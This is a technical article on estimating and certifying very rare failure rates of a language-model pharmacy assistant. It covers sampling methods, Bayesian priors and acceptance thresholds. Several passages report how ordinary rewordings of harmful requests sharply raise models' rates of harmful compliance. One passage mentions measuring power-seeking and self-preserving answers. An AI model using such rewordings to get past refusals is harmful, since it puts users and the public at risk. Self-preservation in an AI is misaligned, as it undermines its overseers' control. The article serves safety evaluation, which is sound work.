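The limit is usually stricter when trials aren't independent. If benchmark prompts come in families of 25 built from the same template, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The factor of 0.77 then becomes 0.93. Kaur notes that this calculation is approximate, because the design effect describes variances and not the chance of a clean test.

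There is evidence that failures cluster strongly in safety tests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three outputs per prompt from each of several models. About 14.4% of the outputs failed, yet 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs had no failures. If every output had failed independently at the average rate, about 63% of the pairs would have had none. Differences between the models explain part of the gap, but the paper also describes the failures as highly concentrated on particular prompts.

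Kaur's limit also assumes a fixed scoring rule, because the rule decides what counts as a failure and so determines p. A stricter rule counts more events as failures, which can raise the failure rate above the boundary. For example, the pharmacy might count every answer that mentions taking two tablets without an explicit warning. If such answers are 100 times as common as dangerous ones, a test can provide much more information about them.

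Suppose a pharmacy runs 3,000 trials and finds no answers in a broader category that includes every dangerous answer. This bounds the rate of answers in that category, and therefore of dangerous answers, at 0.1%. To lower the bound on dangerous answers to one in 100,000, the pharmacy must know that at most one in 100 answers in the category is dangerous. It can't estimate that share from a clean test, because the test produced no answers in the category.

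A skilled attacker can provide evidence with less testing than a fixed list of prompts requires. Kaur counts a campaign of adaptive attacks as one trial, since each attempt builds on the last. If a campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign would shift the odds as much as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. These percentages are invented, and to measure real ones for the one-in-a-million claim, the pharmacy would need assistants known to fail at about that rate. It could make some by planting rare failures, but planted failures, like a judge's known failures, may not resemble natural ones.

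### Starting from a limited belief

If the pharmacy can't run three million trials, it needs evidence from outside the test to support its claim, such as how the developer built the assistant. A Bayesian would put this evidence into the prior. But a full prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and hardly anyone has grounds for that much detail.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only one or two limited beliefs. Among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains.

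To see how this works, take a claim that p is at most 0.01%. The assessor is willing to say only that there is a 50% chance that p is negligible, meaning so small that no feasible test would produce a failure. The other 50% could lie anywhere. The worst place for it is just above 0.01%, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as it can be under a false claim. (If the assessor put that 50% at p = 1%, a few hundred clean trials would nearly rule it out.) After n clean trials, the probability that p is negligible is

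0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9999ⁿ)

With 3,000 clean trials, it rises from 0.5 to 0.57. Reaching 0.95 takes 29,443. The same calculation for other starting beliefs, and for a target of one in a million, gives:

| Prior probability that p is negligible | After 3,000 clean trials, target 0.01% | Clean trials to reach 0.95, target 0.01% | Clean trials to reach 0.95, target one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
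| 0.1 | 0.13 | 51,415 | 5.1 million |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 29,443 | 2.9 million |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 7,472 | 0.75 million |

The ordinary clean test for a 0.01% target takes 29,956 trials, and a 50% prior reduces that by only about 500. The prior saves much testing only if the assessor is already nearly convinced that the model meets the target. For the one-in-a-million target, 3,000 clean trials raise a 50% prior only to 50.1%.

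The method grew partly out of a dispute about Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. Its software protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall an informal argument from that time that people who were reasonably confident of a failure rate of one in 10,000 could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true figure.

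Without test evidence, an expert needs very high confidence to support a claim of a low failure rate. In the worst case, if the expert's bound on the rate is wrong, the system always fails (p = 1). To claim a one in 1,000 chance of failure on the next demand, the expert must then be 99.91% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Before testing, an expert who is 99% sure that p is below 0.05% can claim only that the chance of failure on the next demand is at most 1.05%. After 50 clean trials, this bound falls to 0.057%. More clean trials can never bring it below 0.05%, because the worst-case prior puts no probability on lower values of p. Bishop and colleagues remove this limit by letting the expert also state a probability that the system has no faults.

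The worst prior depends on the question, so an assessor can't find it once and reuse it. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, ask how likely a system is to get through a further period without a failure. Suppose again that p is negligible with probability 0.5 and otherwise equals some rate q, and write x for (1 − q)ⁿ. After n clean trials, the chance that the next n are clean is

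(1 + x²) / (1 + x)

This is never lower than 83%, compared with about 50% under the uniform prior. For n = 3,000, the minimum occurs when q is 0.029%. Keeping the earlier worst case of 0.01% would have given 89%, which is too favourable.

If "negligible" means exactly zero, a single failure proves that p isn't negligible, and no number of later successes can change that. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that under some conservative priors, no amount of failure-free operation is enough after a failure. If "negligible" instead means one in a billion, later successes can restore the belief that p is negligible, but many are needed. With a 50% prior and a target of 0.01%, the pharmacy would need about 145,000 trials, including the one failure and no others, to reach 0.95.

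### What could justify the prior?

For a language model, p is almost never exactly zero. The softmax formula gives every token a positive probability, so at an ordinary temperature every output has some chance of appearing, including the dangerous one. (Some software discards the least probable tokens, which makes certain outputs impossible, but few developers could show that this removes every dangerous answer to every wording.)

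The calculation is still useful. A system that fails once in a billion outputs has a 0.003% chance of failing in 30,000 trials, so the numbers above would hardly change. Strigini and Povyakalo similarly allow replacing perfect software with software whose failure probability is close to zero. It is harder to find a reason to believe that p is that small.

Bishop and colleagues distinguish two ways an expert may reason about a system. The expert may think it is so simple, and so thoroughly verified, that the developers could have got it completely right, or that it is too complex to be free of faults but will fail extremely rarely. The researchers expect real experts to be more comfortable with the first line of reasoning. A language model with billions of learned parameters can support only the second, since no one can read through the parameters and confirm that the model handles missed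 doses correctly.

Past versions could provide some support. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who starts with a uniform prior on a method's success rate and then learns that all n earlier products made by that method met their target. For this assessor, the chance that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes. But the pharmacy would have to know that all five earlier assistants had negligible failure rates, which would have required the same huge tests or millions of checked answers in service. The new assistant would also have to be similar enough to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity.

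Measurements of other models suggest that a high score doesn't guarantee a negligible failure rate. On one template of mathematics problems, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are small or older models, and a wrong sum is a different kind of failure from a dangerous answer about medicine. Still, all three would miss a target failure rate of 0.01% on problems they solve more than 99.9% of the time.

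The best way to justify a strong prior is to change the design. If patients choose from 40 fixed questions and a conventional program shows a pharmacist's written answer to each, an engineer can inspect the whole program and might reasonably believe that it never gives the forbidden advice. If patients instead type freely and a model only chooses which of the 40 answers to show, each answer is still safe for the question it was written for, but the model may pick one meant for a medicine that allows double doses, so the pharmacy has to test how often that happens.

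The regulators of Sizewell B also relied on the plant's design. A simpler hardware system backed up the software, and a review of the whole plant concluded that one software failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable after all. Later testing supported that figure with high confidence.

The pharmacy could similarly place a filter behind the assistant to block any reply that recommends a double dose. If the assistant fails once in 1,000 outputs and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, only one dangerous answer in a million outputs would reach a patient. But the filter's miss rate, like a judge's sensitivity, has to hold for this assistant's own failures. Littlewood and Strigini warn that programs written by separate teams still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and the filter may miss subtle bad advice for the same reason that the assistant produced it. To show directly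 that the filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the assistant's failures, the pharmacy would need to test it on 2,995 of them and find that it blocks every one. At one failure per 1,000 outputs, collecting that many takes about three million outputs.

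## Can special sampling methods estimate failures too rare to observe?

A tester who samples outputs directly learns little about a failure until one occurs, and at a rate of one in a million that takes about a million outputs. Several research groups have tried to estimate such rates from far fewer outputs. Some deliberately make failures more common and then correct the estimate, some extrapolate from a measured trend, and some calculate with the model's token probabilities.

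| Method | What varies | Access the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over outputs | Outputs for one wording | Model weights | Estimate of q(x) |
| Tail extrapolation | Wordings, with q(x) estimated for each | Ordinary sampling, or token probabilities to save money | Forecast for rarer wordings |
| Low-probability estimation over inputs, including multilevel splitting | Inputs, with the temperature at zero | Model weights, and for some methods a formula for the input distribution | Estimate of p |
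| Tree search | Outputs for one wording | Token probabilities and internal activations | Proven lower bound on q(x) |

The weights are the model's learned parameters, and the activations are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A pharmacy that rents its model through a provider's interface usually can't access either. None of the methods gives an upper bound, which an acceptance test needs.

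### Sampling from a model that fails more often

*Importance sampling* draws samples from a different distribution, under which the rare event is common, and then reweights the results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the outputs for one fixed wording of a prompt, sampling from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers much more often.

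Let P(o) be the probability that the original model produces output o, and A(o) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(o) be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Then

q(x) = Σ P(o) · h(o)

Multiplying and dividing each term by A(o) changes nothing:

q(x) = Σ A(o) · [P(o) / A(o)] · h(o)

The second sum is the average, over the altered model's outputs, of a score that is P(o)/A(o) for a failure and 0 for a pass. The tester therefore estimates it by sampling k outputs from the altered model and averaging their scores. Both probabilities are easy to compute because the probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities. The altered model must be able to produce every failure that the original can.

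Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has two dangerous answers to a certain wording, one blunt and one subtle, and the tester tries two altered models:

| Answer | Original | Altered model A | Weight | Altered model B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt failure | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Subtle failure | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.0001% | 80 |
| Safe answer | 99.99% | 50% | counts as 0 | about 50% | counts as 0 |

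The true q(x) is 0.01%. With model A, 500 outputs include about 250 failures, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.01%. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need five million outputs for the same precision, and a direct sample of 500 would contain no failures 95% of the time.

With model B, 500 outputs also include about 250 failures, but almost certainly all of them are blunt. The estimate is then 0.002%, which is five times too low. The standard error is again about 4.5% of the estimate, so the result looks just as precise. The method's estimates still average to the correct rate over many tests, but only because about one test in 2,000 includes a subtle failure, whose weight of 80 raises the estimate to 16%.

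The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal q(x), and a single output would give the exact answer. Building that model would require already knowing the failures. Angell and colleagues approximate it by blending the altered model with the original in various ways and choosing the blend that comes closest to the ideal on a tenth of the test requests. They can judge closeness only from failures that the candidate models produced, so a kind of failure that none of them produced doesn't affect the choice.

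### What repeated sampling found

Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with a small model as the judge. They compared one output per request at temperature zero with 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1:

| Model | Requests that failed on the single output | Requests with at least one failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
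| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column measures how likely a request is to produce at least one failure in 10,000 outputs, not the failure rate per output. A request with a q(x) of 0.01% has a 63% chance of producing at least one, so a model can score high in that column while almost always refusing. The temperature also differs between the columns.

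False alarms by the judge can also inflate these percentages. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear in the right-hand column even if the model never failed. The judge seems to do better than that on Olmo-3-7B's answers, because 17.9% corresponds to only about two false alarms in 100,000 outputs if they are evenly spread. But a judge's accuracy can depend on the model being judged, so some of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B may still be false alarms.

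Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. They found similar savings on questions that don't ask for anything harmful, using 20 leading questions that invite flattery and 20 that invite made-up facts. The savings were larger for flattery, the rarer fault. The flattery result is more relevant to a patient who writes, "I'll just take two tonight, is that right?"

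The check against direct sampling is weakest for very rare failures, where the method would be most useful. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 would therefore usually be excluded, and if it were included, the direct estimate would be at least ten times too high. Agreement at rates of 0.1% or 1% is good evidence that the method works at those rates, but it doesn't show that an estimate of one in a million is right.

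Importance sampling over outputs also cannot replace sampling paraphrases. Even if it showed that the failure probability q(x) was negligible for each of 100 randomly drawn wordings, the assumption-free upper bound on the overall failure probability p would still be 2.95%.

### How far an ordinary rewrite can move the failure rate

Cheap estimates for single wordings do make it possible to compare many wordings. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, for 25 paraphrases of each harmful request. It refused four requests about biological hazards, which left 309. The instructions asked only for paraphrases, not for wordings that might trick the tested model. The estimated failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude from one wording to another. These are two of their examples:

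| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Highest of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 0.0000000005% | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000014% | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 0.000093% | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000013% | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Llama-3.1-8B's rate on the second request rose to 28% when a rewrite replaced "best way" with "leading method" and two other words with near-synonyms.

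The lowest estimates are unreliable because 500 samples can easily miss the kind of failure that matters most at a given wording. The high estimates are easier to verify. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 outputs directly from the unaltered models, using the original wording and then the rewrite with the highest estimate. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original wordings produced at least one failure, compared with 61% of the rewrites. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because these outputs were new, the increase can't be an accident of picking the largest of 25 noisy estimates.

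Still, this compares one wording with the worst of 25, so a typical rewrite would have a smaller effect. Some rewrites also softened the request. One original asked how to confront a neighbour and beat him up, and its rewrite mentioned only a physical confrontation. A model might reasonably answer the milder version more often. Softening doesn't explain the xenophobia example, where the meaning stayed the same.

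A very precise failure rate for one wording can be far from the average over its paraphrases. One rewrite of the xenophobia request makes Llama-3.1-8B fail 28% of the time. If the other 24 rewrites had negligible failure rates, the average over all 25 would be 1.1%, about 86,000 times the rate for the original wording. The intraclass correlation would be about 0.27, because nearly all the failures would come from a single wording.

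It is less clear whether the pharmacy should expect such large differences. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a small change in wording may determine whether a model recognizes a request as harmful. A question about a missed tablet doesn't call for a refusal, so the assistant's failures may vary more gradually with wording. The pharmacy would have to test its own assistant to find out.

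### Extending the trend to rarer wordings

A tester who has estimated q(x) for a sample of wordings may want to know about the worst wording among the next million. If F(τ) is the share of wordings with q(x) of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new wordings exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and used it to predict the worst rates among the remaining 70%. The predictions were close. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request in the second group also had rewrites in the first. Predicting rates for new requests would be harder. Also, if no wording in the sample exceeds τ, the estimated F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, regardless of the number of patients.

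To forecast rarer wordings, Jones and colleagues extend the distribution beyond the data. They first convert each failure probability into a score:

ψ(x) = −log(−log q(x))

The logarithms are natural. The score increases with q(x) and can take any real value, whereas q(x) must lie between 0 and 1.

Extreme-value theory shows that the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the *Gumbel distribution*, for which the chance of exceeding a value z is

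1 − exp(−e^(−(z − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the location and β the spread. When z is large, the inner exponential is a small number, and 1 − exp(−ε) is very close to ε when ε is small. The chance of exceeding z is therefore about e^(−(z − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in z. The same holds for the tail of the individual scores. If S(ψ) is the share of wordings with a score above ψ, then for high scores

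log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The score that only one wording in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so −log n = aψ + b, and

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

The tester estimates q(x) for each sampled wording, fits the line to the ten highest scores, and uses the line to estimate the score for a larger n. The tester then converts that score to a failure probability by inverting the first formula, which gives q = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

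As an example, suppose a sample of 1,000 wordings suggests that one wording in 100 has q(x) above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has it above 0.1%. A straight line through these two points gives:

| How rare the wording is | Failure probability that it exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in a million | 5.4% |

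The forecast is sensitive to the highest values in the sample. If the one-in-1,000 wording failed 0.2% of the time instead of 0.1%, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 wording would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, since all ten come from the top of one random sample.

### How good are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues predicted the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 from samples of 100 to 1,000, by fitting a line to only the ten highest scores. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all since superseded. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, and 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.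 Using fewer data points helped because average wordings are a poor guide to the worst ones.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues saved money by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. Other sentences with the same meaning didn't count, so these tests measured something narrower than a failure. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a telltale word appeared anywhere in the answer. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

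In an experiment closer to ordinary use, they generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs, including medical ones, and measured how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points for questions on which no prompt in the evaluation sample had reached a 50% probability of such an answer, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

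The method can use ordinary sampling, but it needs at least ten wordings with failure probabilities distinguishable from zero. If the pharmacy samples 100 outputs per wording, a wording that fails once in 10,000 outputs will show no failures 99% of the time. An estimate of zero has a score of minus infinity, so no line can be fitted through it. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure small probabilities, and Angell and colleagues offer their estimates for that purpose. The pharmacy would then need the model's weights again.

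The straight line may also not continue beyond the sample. Suppose one wording in 100,000 uses a regional word for "tablet" that always makes the assistant fail. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, and the line in the example will still give 2.1% for wordings that rare.

### Looking for rare inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a model's next token is a particular target token when inputs are drawn from a precisely defined distribution. They set the temperature to zero, so the output is fixed for any given input. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each of three small models, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

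Two of their methods apply importance sampling to inputs. They search for inputs that make the target token more likely, sample mostly from those, and weight each hit by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. The identity is the same as for outputs, but it requires calculating D(x), the probability of each input. The pharmacy can't calculate this for what patients write, but it could for its test distribution if a language model with known weights wrote the paraphrases.

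When the search finds no input that triggers the target token, the estimate is exactly zero. Wu and Hilton give an example where the probability is easy to estimate without finding such an input. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a chosen string. But if we treat the bits as coin tosses, we can calculate that a random text has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it.

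Their other approach, *activation extrapolation*, uses that idea. Just before it scores the possible tokens, the model has reduced the input to a list of several hundred numbers. The main version splits each list into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part of every list with the second part of every other list, so 65,536 real lists yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how often the target token gets the highest score across these.

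Suppose a failure requires both an unusual first part and an unusual second part, and each occurs in 65 of the 65,536 sampled inputs but never in the same one. Direct sampling estimates the failure rate as zero. Recombining the parts gives (65/65,536)², or about one in a million, which is correct if the two parts are independent. If whatever makes the first part unusual tends to make the second unusual too, the real rate is higher. Two quantities can depend on each other in this way even if they are uncorrelated.

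In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than random sampling. But they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester of a real system wouldn't know. They did this partly because their measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

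Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed that adjustment and tried another method on the same problem. *Multilevel splitting*, which comes from statistical physics, treats a rare event as the last of several stages that are each fairly likely. It needs a score s that rises as the event gets closer. If L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are levels of the score, and the event happens at L_K, then

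P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

Six stages with a probability of one in ten each make up an event with a probability of one in a million. The procedure is:

1. Draw a population of, say, 1,000 random candidates and compute the score of each.
2. Set the next level so that a chosen share of them, such as a tenth, lies above it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and change each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes it below the level.
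4. Repeat until the level reaches the event, and multiply the shares that survived.

Parulekar and Liu score each candidate by subtracting the highest score of any other token from the target token's score. They found it impractical to change text in small steps, because replacing one word can have a large effect, so their candidates are lists of activations instead. They draw these from a distribution fitted to the activations that real inputs produce. This avoids the search for a triggering input, but the fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail, and an activation list that triggers the token may not correspond to any text a person could write.

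The three approaches failed in different ways. Importance sampling over inputs often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high, and the error grew as the tokens got rarer. Splitting was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token.

Which method came out best depended on how the comparison penalized errors. Wu and Hilton's measure, for a true probability p and an estimate e, is

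p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. Under this measure and similar ones, activation extrapolation beat splitting because it tended to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. A pharmacy that fears a dangerous release more than a delayed one would prefer the method that overestimates, even though its typical error is larger.

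Both papers study much simpler cases than a pharmacy assistant. The models have one to four layers, the input tokens are independent of each other, and the "failure" is a single token. At a true probability of one in a billion, the 4.3 billion reference runs contain only about four failures, so the reference values are uncertain by about half. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic tool and say it can't certify safety.

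To use splitting on whole answers, the pharmacy would need a score that rises steadily as an answer approaches dangerous advice. A judge's rating from 0 to 100 might work for "take two tablets", since vaguer suggestions to catch up on the missed dose could get intermediate scores. But suppose the assistant also occasionally tells a patient with 20-milligram tablets to take 40 milligrams tonight. If the judge gives no partial marks to answers that lead towards this wording, the sampled answers move towards "take two tablets" and never reach "take 40 milligrams".

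### Adding up the branches of an answer

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound that has no sampling error. They fix one wording and represent all possible answers as a tree. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds a token with the probability the model assigns it. A partial answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all complete answers that are failures would give q(x) exactly, but the tree is far too large for that.

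A partial sum gives a lower bound on q(x), because the missing terms can't be negative. The search can also stop early on a branch if the partial answer is already a failure and nothing that follows could undo it. Every continuation is then a failure too, so the branch's full probability is added to the sum. If the assistant begins its answer with "Yes" 0.2% of the time, and continues with "take two tonight" in 5% of those cases, the branch has a probability of 0.002 × 0.05, or 0.01%, so q(x) is at least 0.01%.

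That shortcut works only if failure is defined so that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever follows, as Nazeri and colleagues assume. In several of their experiments, the judge was a list of forbidden words, which always satisfies this assumption. But an assistant might write, "Yes, take two tonight. Sorry, that's wrong: never double the dose." If the pharmacy's judge passes that answer, the tester can't count the whole branch as failures after the first sentence and has to generate the complete answers.

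Nazeri and colleagues use the model's activations to guess which partial answers are likely to become harmful, and they explore those first. A bad guess wastes time and leaves the lower bound too low, but the bound is still valid, and a longer search can only raise it.

A comparison of the tree search with ordinary sampling used four harmful requests and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. In almost every setting, the search proved that the failure probability was above zero, while sampling found no failures. The proven lower bounds ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to 0.00013%. The upper confidence bounds from sampling were between 3.8% and 28.4%, because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 11 to 95 complete answers. In one setting, the two methods together show only that the failure probability lies between 0.00006% and 4.9%, so the upper bound is more than 80,000 times the lower bound.

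### Rejecting is easier than accepting

A lower bound can be enough to fail the assistant. If the pharmacy draws wordings at random and proves a lower bound on q(x) for each, the expected average of those bounds is at most p. So a lower confidence bound on that expected average is also one on p, and if it exceeds 0.1%, the assistant should fail. Any failures that the search missed would only put p further above the bound.

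Before accepting the assistant, the pharmacy has to account for the failures that the search missed. An altered model that often outputs "two tablets" may never output "40 milligrams". The importance-sampling estimate will then be too low, with a small standard error, even if the second failure is the more common one. The standard error reflects only the variation among the sampled outputs, and drawing more of them from the same altered model shrinks it further.

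The tester here needs some outputs from the original model, just as a harsh test needs some messages from real usage. If each output is equally likely to come from either model, no weight can exceed 2. But only the outputs from the original model, about half of the total, can reveal kinds of failure that the altered model never produces. If no such failure appears in n outputs, the upper confidence bound on the rate of these failures is therefore about 6/n, compared with 3/n for ordinary sampling.

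The tree could in principle also give an upper bound. If the tester finds safe answers with a combined probability of 99.95%, the failure probability is at most 0.05%. But this is impractical for answers of normal length. Suppose the most probable next token always has a probability of 90%. The most probable 100-token answer then has a probability of 0.003%, and every other one is at most one-ninth as probable. Covering 99.9% of the total probability would take at least 300,000 answers.

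Calculating q(x) exactly becomes practical when outputs are very short. In the design where a model only chooses which of 40 pharmacist-written answers to show, it could output the answer's number as a single token. If the model doesn't write out any reasoning first, one run gives the probability of each choice, so the pharmacy can calculate q(x) for that wording without sampling any outputs. To show that p is below 0.1% for patients who type freely, the pharmacy would still need at least 2,995 independently drawn wordings.

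## How is the acceptance threshold chosen, and what does a complete test plan contain?

The pharmacy's threshold of 0.1% has had no justification so far. It can't come from the test results, because it depends on how many patients ask and what happens to those who get the dangerous answer. Suppose a national chain adopts the assistant and receives 20,000 missed-dose questions a day. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the assistant would tell about 20 patients a day to take two tablets. Lower tolerances require much larger tests:

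| Dangerous answers tolerated | Failure rate | Clean trials, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 a day | 0.005% | 59,914 |
| 1 a week | 0.0007% | about 419,000 |
| 1 a year | 0.000014% | about 21.9 million |

One failure a year is a rate of about 1.4 in 10 million questions. By the rule of three, a test with no failures must include about three times the number of questions in which the chain would tolerate one failure. Here, that is three years' worth of questions.

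The expected number of dangerous answers is the number of questions multiplied by the failure rate in use, even if the failures cluster on a few wordings. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses the same multiplication, but it counts any output, including gibberish, as a failure unless its judge labels it safe and coherent. A tolerance of one dangerous answer a year makes sense only if the test counts nothing but dangerous answers as failures.

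### Severity, later checks and the existing service

Not every dangerous answer does harm. If the chain can say how many serious injuries a year it would tolerate, the threshold is

p0 = T / (N · c · h)

T is the tolerated number of serious injuries a year, N is the number of questions a year (here 7.3 million), c is the share of dangerous answers that get past any later check, and h is the share of patients receiving such an answer who are seriously harmed.

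With T = 1 and no later check, the 0.1% threshold is low enough only if at most one dangerous answer in 7,300 leads to serious harm. If one in 100 does, the threshold falls to 0.0014%. If a pharmacist then reads every answer before it goes out and stops 95% of the dangerous ones, the threshold rises to 0.027%, and showing that the model meets it takes about 10,900 clean trials.

The chain needs evidence for c and h as much as for p. The pharmacist has to catch 95% of this assistant's errors at a normal working pace, and someone who sees hundreds of safe answers for each dangerous one may stop reading closely. The value of h differs between medicines, so two medicines with the same rule about missed doses can need very different thresholds.

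The chain could also compare the assistant with the service it replaces. Suppose pharmacists now answer these questions by phone, and a review of 5,000 randomly chosen calls finds ten in which they gave the forbidden advice. The observed rate is 0.2%, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.11%, so to meet a threshold of 0.1% the assistant would have to give that advice less often than the pharmacists do. But a chat service is easier to reach than a phone line, and if it attracts three times as many questions, the number of dangerous answers can rise while the rate falls. Whether patients are worse off then depends on how many of the additional patients would otherwise have read the leaflet and how many would have guessed.

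### What the standards specify

Engineers who design safety systems for machinery derive their targets in a similar way. The main international standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic and programmable safety systems. According to SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, an assessment under the standard starts from the risk that the equipment and its controls pose alone, which safety functions must then reduce to a tolerable level. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* describes the resulting requirement as a probability that the safety function will perform satisfactorily.

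The standard groups these requirements into four safety integrity levels, and according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, each level corresponds to a target failure measure. A level 1 function that is needed at most about once a year must fail on fewer than one demand in ten. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands.

A rate below 0.1% would meet the level 3 target on this scale, but the assistant answers 20,000 questions a day, and the standard has a different scale for functions in frequent or continuous use. That scale limits dangerous failures per hour, and even level 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. At 0.1%, the assistant would give 20 dangerous answers a day, or nearly one an hour. Neither scale fits advice to thousands of separate patients very well, so the chain can derive its threshold the same way, but it can't reuse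 the standard's numbers.

Part 5 of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), gives several methods for setting a safety integrity level, and the choice among them depends on the sector and the circumstances. One method is layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each protective layer fails. The factor c accounts for the pharmacist's check in the same way. All the methods start from a tolerable risk, which IEC 61508 doesn't prescribe.

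Recent guidance on testing language models focuses on how to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by a group of government bodies, recommends running several trials per item and using a power analysis to choose the number of items. It does not cover interpreting results or testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the chain's question involves both.

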